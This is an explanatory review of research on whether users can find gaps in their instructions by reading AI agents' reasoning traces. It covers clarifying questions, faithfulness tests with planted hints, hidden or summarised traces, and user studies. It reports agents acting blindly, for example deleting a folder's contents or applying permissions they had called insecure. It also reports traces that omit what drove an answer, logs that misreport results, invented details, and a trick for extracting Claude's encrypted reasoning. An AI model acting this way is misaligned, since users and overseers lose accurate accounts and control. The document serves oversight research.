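OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models' raw traces, so some agents may also have considered the ambiguity in text that the judge never received. The visible text may not reflect what drove the agent's choice. OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.4, and their rates may differ.

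### What happened when the agents could ask

In another condition, the agents could look through the data and then ask one question of fewer than 50 words before modelling. A second model, which knew the intended target or score, answered truthfully. Gemini 3 Flash then chose an unintended target in 2% of runs, down from 43%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4%, down from 59%. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 63% to 24%. Its average score rose from 0.32 to 0.52, compared with 0.61 on the complete tasks.

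These results are for a respondent who always knows the answer and replies at once. Some people wouldn't know which score they wanted. But a real conversation could include several questions, and these agents could ask only one.

The agents were poor at judging when a question was necessary. With a prompt that simply allowed one question, they asked one on 94% to 100% of the ambiguous target tasks, but also on 51% to 100% of the complete ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one on every task in both sets. On the complete target tasks, 88% of its questions were about style. Gemini 3 Flash's unnecessary questions on the complete scoring tasks were mostly requests for modelling advice, which the respondent had to refuse.

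A stricter prompt told the agents to ask only when the prompt and data didn't settle the matter, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Questions about complete tasks fell to 8% or less. For tasks with an ambiguous target, the stricter prompt worked well with Gemini 3 Flash, which asked about 96% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which asked about 94%, but GPT-5.4 asked about only 33%. When the score was missing, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano never asked, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about 5% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash about 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to good judgement, asking about 70% of the tasks that lacked a score and none of the complete ones. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt was reliable in both sets.

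Gemini 3.1 Pro never mentioned the missing score in its traces during the audit, when it had no chance to ask. When it could ask, it raised the missing score in 70% of the same tasks, even under the strict prompt. The invitation to ask seems to have made it look for a gap that it overlooked in ordinary work. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern with the unclear target. It named or hinted at the gap in 58% of its traces but asked in only 33% of runs under the strict prompt. The prompts differed between these runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reading traces and letting the model ask can each reveal gaps that the other misses, even with the same model and task.

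### Models that notice a gap and carry on

Other researchers have also found that models can recognise a gap without acting on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" without a year. Most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but they nearly always just answered when asked the question itself. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

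The models may not have been aware of the ambiguity while they answered. A request to judge a question may itself prompt a model to look for other meanings, as the chance to ask seems to have done with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, so their judgements were rather indiscriminate. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages helped them find an answer, but not find out what the person meant. Similarly, an agent with access to the owner's accounts has plenty of data it can use to carry out the wrong reading.

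Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two open models questions that lacked a necessary piece of information, mostly in mathematics, science and medicine. A judge model checked whether the model recognised in its reasoning trace that something was missing, and whether its final answer abstained, meaning that it pointed out the missing information instead of committing to a solution. Gu and colleagues checked 200 abstentions by hand and found that the model had recognised the missing information in all of them. Subtracting the share of questions with an abstention from the share with recognition therefore gives approximately the share for which only the trace contained a warning.

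For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, *D* was 45.3% and *A* was 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. So in about 27% of cases for the first model and 32% for the second, the answer gave an unsupported solution even though someone reading the trace could have learned that information was missing. In roughly half of all cases, though, even the trace showed no sign that the model had recognized the problem.

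After training, the trace contained almost no warnings that were absent from the answer. Gu and colleagues taught the models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. Recognition rose to 88.7% and abstention to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model, while both ended up between 72% and 73% for the Qwen model. However, the share of complete questions answered correctly fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for one model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the other. Reading traces is therefore useful partly because of a fault in the models that developers can partly repair. On questions where the trained models still noticed nothing, the user could only hope to spot an unmarked assumption in the trace.

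More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to better behaviour. In examples from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), models without a reasoning stage soon identified the missing condition in a mathematics problem, and either declined to answer or asked the user to supply it. Reasoning models wrote at great length about the same kind of problem, then answered anyway. One of them based its answer on an assumption it had invented. A user might easily recognise the assumption, but would have to find it in a very long text.

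*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) presents BLIND-ACT, a test in which agents operate a simulated desktop. Thirty of its 90 tasks are ambiguous or lack details. In one, the user asks the agent to run "the script" that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed which one to run from the file names, without opening either script, and deleted everything in the folder.

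Across nine models from 2025 and earlier, the agents showed what the researchers call blind goal-directedness in an average of 74% of the ambiguous tasks, and carried out their unwanted plans in 43%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of blind goal-directedness, at 57%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 90%. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in everyday work.

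Their examples show how different the traces behind a bad action can be. When asked to open up the permissions on some files, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, suggested a safer setting and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a requested disk partition was far larger than the disk and went ahead because the user had asked for it. A reader could have caught both problems from the traces. GPT-4.1 copied a threatening message to post as a comment, and it wrote a good deal about where to click and which keyboard shortcuts to use but nothing about whether it should post the message. All three examples concern risks rather than missing details, but a trace for the owner's emails could easily resemble GPT-4.1's, with plenty of query syntax and nothing about who should be on the list.

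Shayegani and colleagues also tried a prompt that told agents to pause and reflect before each step. Across all 90 tasks, it cut Claude Opus 4's rate of blind behaviour from 63% to 21% and GPT-4.1's from 84% to 44%. When agents given such prompts still did something harmful, they sometimes described the danger more explicitly first. Users could prevent the harm if they read the trace in time to interrupt, but otherwise they would have a clear account of the problem only after the damage was done.

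### Expressions of doubt that mean little

If readers treat every "maybe" as a sign of a gap, they will find far too many. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied 15,282 responses from 15 small open models, some trained for reasoning and some not. A judge model recorded which kinds of behaviour appeared in each response, including expressions of doubt, self-correction and recognition of missing information. For each behaviour *b*, the researchers then calculated what they call its lift:

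Lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent)

The reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the test, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models. Responses that expressed doubt were correct less often, by 14 percentage points for text models and 16 for models that also process images. Hard problems might explain this, since they produce both doubt and mistakes. So the researchers had one model solve each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared solutions to the same problem. For the reasoning version of the model, solutions that expressed doubt were then practically as accurate as those that didn't. Nyandwi and colleagues use the term *Amplification-Lift Gap* for the mismatch between the habits that reasoning training strengthens most and those most closely associated with correct answers.

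Recognising missing information was among the behaviours with the highest lift, and reasoning training hardly increased it. This supports paying more attention to a sentence that identifies what is missing than to a general "hmm, maybe". The support is only indirect, because the problems were exam-style questions with a correct answer, not instructions with a gap. Judge models also agreed with each other less about this behaviour than about most of the others.

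Hesitations may be more informative when counted together than when read one at a time. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the number of points in a trace where the next word is very uncertain, often marked by words such as "maybe" and "wait", can help to estimate how confident the model is. A program could count these points, but the count wouldn't show whether the task was hard or the instruction was unclear.

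Asking a model directly whether an instruction is ambiguous also produces many false alarms. Yang and colleagues asked models released between 2023 and early 2025 about programming requirements and ambiguous rewrites of them. Only about half of the models' warnings were correct. A model that called everything ambiguous would do as well, because there were equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requirements. In one set of tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the requirements that contained a word with two meanings, and its precision of 50.8% implies that it also flagged about 94% of the clear originals.

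Such a model would help even less where gaps are rarer. GPT-4 flagged 79% of the ambiguous requirements in the same set, and its precision of 55% implies that it also flagged about 64% of the clear ones. If only one in five of a user's requirements were ambiguous, about 24% of its warnings would be right. Warnings were also often vague. In another set, Claude 3.5 detected that something was unclear in 73% of the requirements with ambiguous grammar but could not identify what. It identified the unclear passage in a further 8%, and offered plausible interpretations or options for clarification in 17%.

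Newer models may well give fewer false warnings, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's restraint on complete tasks suggests. But even a correct warning can be about a harmless gap, and a reader who stops to consider it may then skim past a harmful one.

### When the model knows only one reading

A model can recognise an alternative only if it has the knowledge that makes the alternative possible. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned about both films has to choose between the two answers, but if it has learned only about the later film, the question appears to it to have one answer.

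Tang and colleagues call the number of correct answers a question allows its *world ambiguity*, and the number of those answers that a particular model can produce the question's *model ambiguity*. If a question has two correct answers and the model can produce only one, its world ambiguity is two and its model ambiguity is one. In their tests, more capable models covered more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of covering them all.

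To estimate *M*(*x*), they ask a model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, for example one that names the 1967 film. The model then answers the new question several times, and they keep the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. This removes many invented alternatives but can't recover answers missing from the original lists. On 1,000 ambiguous questions, GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, scored 49 out of 100 with this method on a measure that combines missed and wrongly included answers. It scored 47 when asked once for a list, so the extra checking evidently helped it little.

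The researchers' definition leaves out readings that a model can identify but can't answer, so a small *M*(*x*) doesn't prove that the model can't identify the alternatives. For instance, a model might be able to identify two possible films but not say who was in the older one. It could still ask which film the user meant.

The owner's agent mostly lacked knowledge of her firm, which it could get only from the files or from her. If it opened the disputed invoices halfway through the job, it would face a new choice, and its trace might then record a gap that it could not have asked about earlier.

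The user's knowledge has limits too. If she has seen only the 2016 film, she may not know that her question about the snake is ambiguous, and the name "Scarlett Johansson" in a trace will look right to her. An unmarked reading is informative mainly when the user knows something that the model doesn't. When the model knows more, she can learn about the other reading only if the model spells it out in its trace, its answer or a question.

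## Which reasoning users see and whether it is what mattered

Even if a model writes down how it interpreted an instruction, the user may never see that text, because many products show only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. The reasoning can also leave out what determined the model's choice.

### What the main products show

Only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reliably give access to the full reasoning trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return at most a summary through their APIs, the interfaces that connect other companies' software to their models. The table is current as of late 2026, except for the entry on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which dates from the spring.

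| Where | Shown by default | Available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Full trace, if the application displays it | Full trace |
| OpenAI's API | Answer only | Summary |
| Anthropic's API, newer Claude models | Answer and an empty reasoning field | Summary, or short progress updates (in beta) |
| Google's Gemini API | Answer only | Summary |
| Google's Agent Studio | Summary in a folded panel | Same summary, unfolded |
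| Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent | Reasoning in a folded row | Unfolded view |
| Claude Code | No reasoning | Summary |

What the owner of the wholesale firm can read therefore depends on whoever built her agent. If the developer didn't request summaries, she has none to read. OpenAI may also require a developer's organisation to verify its identity before providing summaries from the latest models. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models, documents the same kind of optional summary for GPT-6 Astra.

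In early 2025, Anthropic's API returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the first Claude 4 models, Anthropic summarised only the longer thought processes, according to a company document that Willison quotes. Now no setting returns the raw text, and Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

A developer who asks for summaries won't always get one. Current Claude models decide how much to reason, and if they skip reasoning on a simple request, there is nothing to summarise. Google's summaries can also be empty when the model has reasoned too little, according to the Japanese edition of its documentation, *Gemini の思考*. In a 2025 forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that OpenAI's models returned empty summaries even with the most detailed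 setting. One saw this happen often when the model decided to call a tool, and another reported a single response with 12 empty summaries. These are anecdotes about older models, but missing summaries are a particular problem at tool calls because that is when an agent acts.

### Why companies hide the raw trace

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, explains why the company hides raw traces from users. It says OpenAI might one day monitor traces for signs that a model is manipulating the user. This works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the trace to follow its content policies or please users. But without that training, a trace may contain material the company doesn't want to show people. The paper also cites user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out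 how its models should behave, repeats two of these reasons, competition and the possibility that traces include "unaligned content".

Anthropic's main stated concern is distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output. According to *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent this, but people found they could get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing the earlier part of a conversation. For some models and accounts, the API now checks that nobody has changed the part of the conversation that precedes a block of reasoning. Anthropic also says that models trained on Claude's reasoning may gain its abilities without its safeguards, and that traces can contain private information. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes how to get summaries but gives no reason for withholding the full text.

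These reasons for hiding a whole trace apply much less to showing the owner a single sentence such as "I'm counting every balance above zero as unpaid", which is inoffensive and of little use to a competitor. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace has disadvantages, and said it tries to compensate by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. In the data science tests, however, GPT-5.4's answers hardly ever invited the user to correct its choice of column.

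Claude Code's interface hides the reasoning for the more mundane reason that most people don't look at it, according to Boris Cherny, who works on the tool and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. Leaving out the summaries also makes the tool respond faster. Cherny may well be right about most people, but those who do look can lose something they rely on.

### Users who want to stop an agent early

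One of them is abdoomalik, who posted *Not being able to see what the agent is doing* on Cursor's user forum. He used to watch the agent's reasoning as it worked, stop it when it started from a wrong assumption, and supply the missing context. He estimated that this happened in almost half of his requests. When the reasoning seemed to have disappeared, he felt he was giving the agent "a blind task", and he worried that mistakes would spread through several files before he saw the result.

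A Cursor staff member replied that the reasoning was still there. A new layout had folded it into a row that users had to click, and they could change a setting to show more detail by default. abdoomalik found the setting and was satisfied. His complaint was about a folded panel, and "almost half" is one annoyed user's guess. But he was an experienced user who wanted the information, and he still thought the new layout had removed it. Someone who has never seen a trace has even less reason to click on the row.

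The action log can serve the same purpose. A Claude Code user called steinnes, who replied to Cherny in another discussion, had often noticed which files the agent was reading and interrupted it to give it more context. He complained that recent updates made it harder to see which files those were. A programmer can learn a good deal from file names about how an agent has understood a task. The owner would learn less from her log, because the agent would open the accounts no matter which customers it meant to email.

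To stop an agent, the user has to see its reasoning while it works. Anthropic and Google can both stream summaries as the model reasons, so this is technically possible even without the raw trace. Google mainly recommends that developers read summaries afterwards, when a response isn't what they expected, to see how the model broke down the task. That is sensible advice for improving a prompt, but it wouldn't have helped the owner, who saw "Done" and had no particular reason to investigate.

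If she became suspicious a week later, the reasoning might no longer be available. In *Agent replies/thinking/reasoning in IDE missing*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that messages visible during a task vanish when the task ends and are also missing from the exported conversation. In the blog post *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the writer describes opening the session logs that Claude Code had saved to disk and finding an encrypted signature about 600 characters long where he had expected the reasoning.

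### How a summary can lose a gap

Someone who writes a summary has to decide what matters. In a long trace about unpaid invoices, most of the text might be about the database structure, a failed query and the wording of the email, while the decision to count every balance above zero takes up half a sentence. The agent didn't mark it as a decision, so the model that writes the summary could easily leave it out.

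A summary can also hide the choice by describing it more generally. "Select every customer with a balance above zero" might become "Identified the customers who haven't paid". This is accurate in a sense, but it replaces the agent's specific interpretation with the owner's ambiguous words. She would read them as she meant them and see nothing wrong.

A gap that the agent names, such as the one about part payments, is more likely to survive in a summary because the agent spends a few sentences on it. If so, summaries would keep the gaps the agent noticed and lose many of those it didn't. Reading a trace has the clearest advantage over a clarifying question for these unnoticed gaps.

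Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's reasoning, but it gives no figures. In its documentation's example, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and the summary includes every division. That calculation takes only four lines, so the example doesn't show whether a summary of an hour of an agent's work would be as complete. Claude never receives the summary, so it can't point out that something important is missing.

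On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the returned reasoning are more detailed than the rest. Anthropic describes this detail as particularly helpful for improving prompts, which makes sense because those lines often restate the request. On Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent model, users see a summary from the first word.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how often summaries drop an assumption. They could collect reasoning traces known to contain a particular assumption from open-weight models, have another model summarise them, and count how many summaries still contain it, ideally counting named gaps and unmarked readings separately. Until someone does this for the summaries that products use, a summary that mentions no assumption is poor evidence that the model made none.

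### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

Even a complete trace may omit what determined the model's output. To test this, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint was probably responsible, and a second model checks whether this appears in the trace. In Anthropic's tests in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

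Anthropic later reported that newer Claude models followed hints so rarely that the test no longer worked. But a 2026 repeat of the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, found that all of them still followed hints, though less often when the hint pointed to a wrong answer. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

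All thirty also acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median difference was 34 percentage points, or 19 after excluding questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. This may be because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to discuss it, whereas a correct hint agrees with it and needs no comment. By analogy, a model might write least about an assumption that seems natural to it. But the number of correct hints was small for most models, and nobody has tested the analogy.

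The exact rates in this test are not very reliable. An older judge model found much less faithfulness than a newer one in the same DeepSeek-R1 traces. For the newest models, researchers, like users, had only summaries of the reasoning, so the judge couldn't tell whether the model had failed to mention the hint or the summary had left it out.

The hint tests show that something can decide a model's result without appearing in its trace, so a trace that mentions no alternatives doesn't show that the owner's instruction had only one meaning. The tests don't measure how often models leave out their assumptions about instructions, though. A hint is a shortcut that the model can use without mentioning it, and sometimes might be expected not to use. An assumption about what "paid" means is different because it is part of the job, and the agent has to express it somewhere, if only in a database query.

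They also give her a reason to distrust the agent's explanations. It wrote that it would include customers with part payments because they still owed money, but it might have included them simply because the query was easier to write that way. This matters less for finding a gap, because she only needs to learn that part payments required a decision, and she can learn that from a false reason as well as a true one. To check whether the agent did what it wrote, she can compare the trace with the action log.

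### What a model doesn't need to write down

The evaluation organisation METR objected that the hints in the original tests were too easy. A model produces text one token at a time, using one pass through its network for each. If the model can understand a hint within a single pass, it gains nothing by writing about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR treats the trace as a scratchpad that a model uses when it needs one, and expects the trace to be most informative about work the model can't do without it.

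To test this, they wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and combined them with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve. One clue, a note attached to a code change, gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They also estimated how well each model understood each clue when it wasn't allowed to reason in writing. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

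In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model worked it out. Anthropic's standard is stricter and counts a trace as faithful only if it acknowledges the clue. By that standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even with complicated clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

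The argument is bad news for the owner because a harmful gap can be very easy to fill, which makes the agent less likely to write about it. Reading "haven't paid" as "has a balance above zero" is easy for a current model, so her agent had no need to discuss it. Deciding what to do about part payments took more thought, and that decision appeared in the trace. The data science agents fit the same pattern to some extent. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out its elaborate theory about the two columns in the bike task, but no agent's trace mentioned the missing score.

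Sometimes the agent writes no reasoning at all. Cherny, again as bcherny, examined a user's Claude Code sessions in which the agent had made up details, including a version number and a list of software packages. He reported that the model had produced no reasoning in the turns with invented details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that the model was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested a setting that gives it a fixed amount. This was an early diagnosis based on one user's sessions, but inventing a detail is a way of filling a gap, and here users had no reasoning to read that could have exposed it. "Email the customers who haven't paid" also looks like a simple request, so a model might give it too little reasoning as well.

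METR found that an unfaithful trace can still show that a model relied on a clue. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each problem, trace and answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the model had really solved the problem. OpenAI's o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that relied on a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. A model that hasn't worked out a solution can't easily write a convincing one, even if it never mentions the clue. The owner could similarly notice that her agent went from "haven't paid" to a query without considering due dates. But o3 had careful instructions about what to look for, and she would have to think of due dates herself.

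### Whether a weaker reader can follow the trace

A trace can be complete and faithful and still be hard to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models on mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They left out the leading commercial models because these provide only summaries of their traces.

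Their measure, *transfer utility*, is based on how much a trace helps a weaker model. They show the weaker model the first part of a trace, ask it to finish the problem, and repeat this with longer and longer parts. Let *μ*(*x*) be the share of attempts that succeed after the weaker model has seen the first *x* per cent of the trace, and let *X* be the set of cut-off points. The main score is the average over all of them:

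*U* = (1/|*X*|) × Σ *μ*(*x*), summed over every *x* in *X*

For example, if a weaker model succeeded 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the time after seeing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of each trace, *U* would be 55%. A second score measures whether the help is spread evenly through the trace or comes all at once, for instance because the answer appears in the first line.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the most correct answers, 81%, but its traces ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. The second most accurate model, GPT-OSS-20B, ranked ninth. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth for accuracy, ranked first and third for transfer utility. Across all the models, accuracy and transfer utility had a fairly weak negative correlation of −0.39. These results are more mixed than Roytburg and colleagues' conclusion that the best performers rank among the lowest.

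Transfer utility is only a stand-in for how well a person could read the trace. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers and acknowledge that legibility for people may differ. Longer traces tended to score higher. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second, averaged 5,716 tokens, about eight times as many as Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh. Traces from Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were also quite repetitive. A small model can use all that text, but a person looking for one wrong assumption would probably prefer the shorter trace.

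The weaker models also had a different job from the owner's. They needed help reaching a known correct answer, whereas she knows what she meant and the agent doesn't. A trace that clearly explained how to email all 41 customers would help a weaker model do the same, but it would be useful to the owner only if she noticed that 18 of them weren't late.

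## What people notice when they read traces

To find a gap in her instructions by reading a trace, the owner of the wholesale firm must read the sentence that contains the agent's choice and recognise that the choice isn't what she meant. Several recent studies have tested how well people do something similar, but the participants mostly looked for mistakes in tasks the researchers had set, so the results apply to her only indirectly.

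### The aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Its interface shows the agent's plan, a text description of each action, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can also watch the browser live, change the plan or take over.

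In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and would visit four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the affected participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

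The question also had gaps. Ticket prices varied from day to day, so the answer depended on when the family would visit. The three participants who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. The aquarium also had a separate price for residents of Washington state, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Even then, the agent struggled to get the resident prices these two wanted. This is the closest these studies come to comparing watching with asking, with only one person in each case.

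Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had specified something else, so the residency assumption isn't one of the ten errors. A Washington resident who missed the assumption could have received an answer that the researchers scored as correct but that was wrong for her family.

The agent's assumption about where the user lived seems to have depended on the website's layout. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed there that the user lived in Washington. At the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed that the user didn't. The agent can leave a box unticked without deliberating, so a trace might well not mention it, and someone watching would have to notice that the agent hadn't ticked it.

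Participants checked the agent's work in different ways. Four focused on the final answer. Four looked further only if something in the output seemed wrong, but a wrong figure for a family's savings can look plausible. Another participant noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website, which "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

The text could also mislead people who did read it. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, and the log showed three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

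Some gaps appeared only after the agent had started work. Several participants changed what they wanted when they saw partial results, for example by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. This fits Slovic's evidence that people often construct their preferences as they go. Users can't find these gaps by reading a trace of the agent's first steps, because they haven't yet formed the preferences that the trace would conflict with.

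### A reasonable process taken as proof

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick next to each one the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions behind the answer, for example that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

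Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. The full trace stayed available beside each display.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each design had its own three tasks, so the differences may come from the tasks. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. People also spent longest with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so some of its advantage may come from slower checking.

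Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart of the owner's task would probably have boxes for querying the accounts, writing the reminder and sending it. The boxes would be the same whether the reminder went to all 41 customers or only to the 23 who are late, because the only difference is one condition in the account query.

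The agent's process was more useful to participants who compared it with what they would have done themselves. One rejected an answer about hikes recommended by parents because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. The owner could ask herself how she would pick the customers, then look for the step where the agent checked the due dates.

That is harder once she has started to follow the agent's account. Another participant complained that the citations in agentic browsers "force us to go on the same path" as the agent, although the web has many other sources. This participant especially liked the list of assumptions because it showed what else was possible.

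### Quicker checks and more confidence

The third study combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with one much like the original. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

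The new interface reduced the average time people took to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Judging by the reported averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The gain came entirely from the correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary interface and none with the new one. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

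These results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it. The new interface showed no sign of helping people catch more errors, even though it displayed the agent's assumptions prominently.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. The researchers made the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. One participant justified a verdict by saying that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. A list of sensible assumptions can evidently reassure people, as a sensible process can.

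Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. For example, the owner might correctly confirm that 41 customers had a balance and that the agent sent 41 emails.

### Fluency mistaken for understanding

A much larger experiment suggests that visible reasoning can raise people's trust without improving their judgement. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic questions of the kind used in US law school admissions. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once per question but could choose their own answers. The researchers chose questions on which the chatbot's models scored five out of ten, so always copying the chatbot would have given a mediocre result.

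One group saw only the chatbot's answers. A second group saw a full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The third saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimates | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

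People who saw full traces did worst but thought they had done about as well as everyone else. In all three groups, a person's estimate of their score was almost unrelated to their actual score.

The length of the traces may not be the only cause of the lower scores. GPT-5 doesn't provide its full reasoning, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group and GPT-5 for the other two. The models had the same score on the questions, but one may have argued more persuasively for its wrong answers. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

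The comparison between summaries and bare answers is better controlled because GPT-5 produced both. The summaries didn't reliably change scores, but they made people trust the chatbot more. This suggests that a summary of the agent's reasoning might make the owner more comfortable with the 41 emails without making her more likely to question them.

Fernandes and colleagues think people mistake the fluency of the reasoning for evidence of their own understanding. Both groups that saw reasoning found the chatbot more interesting and enjoyable to use, and this enjoyment predicted overestimation better than trust did. Their explanation is plausible, but participants rated the chatbot after finishing the questions, so believing they had done well may have made people enjoy it more.

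Participants described using the model's reasoning in several ways. In the full-trace group, 35% relied on the chatbot as their main source of answers. One of them "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% let the trace guide them through the problem, and 10% found it a burden, including someone who asked the model to "dumb it down". Only 21% worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning. In the summary group, 29% did this, including one who wrote, "When I disagreed with the model, I checked its reasoning against my own."

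People may also be poor judges of how carefully they read. The three groups reported about the same workload. Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. The correlation was weak, but it gives the owner little reason to trust her feeling that she has checked a trace properly.

### The formats people prefer

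Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of the reasoning matters. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering with six prompting methods, each producing a different layout. They kept only problems that all six methods solved correctly, then planted one error in some of the traces. Fifty participants tried to find the errors and later chose their favourite format.

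| Format | Preferred overall | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.0% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22.0% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
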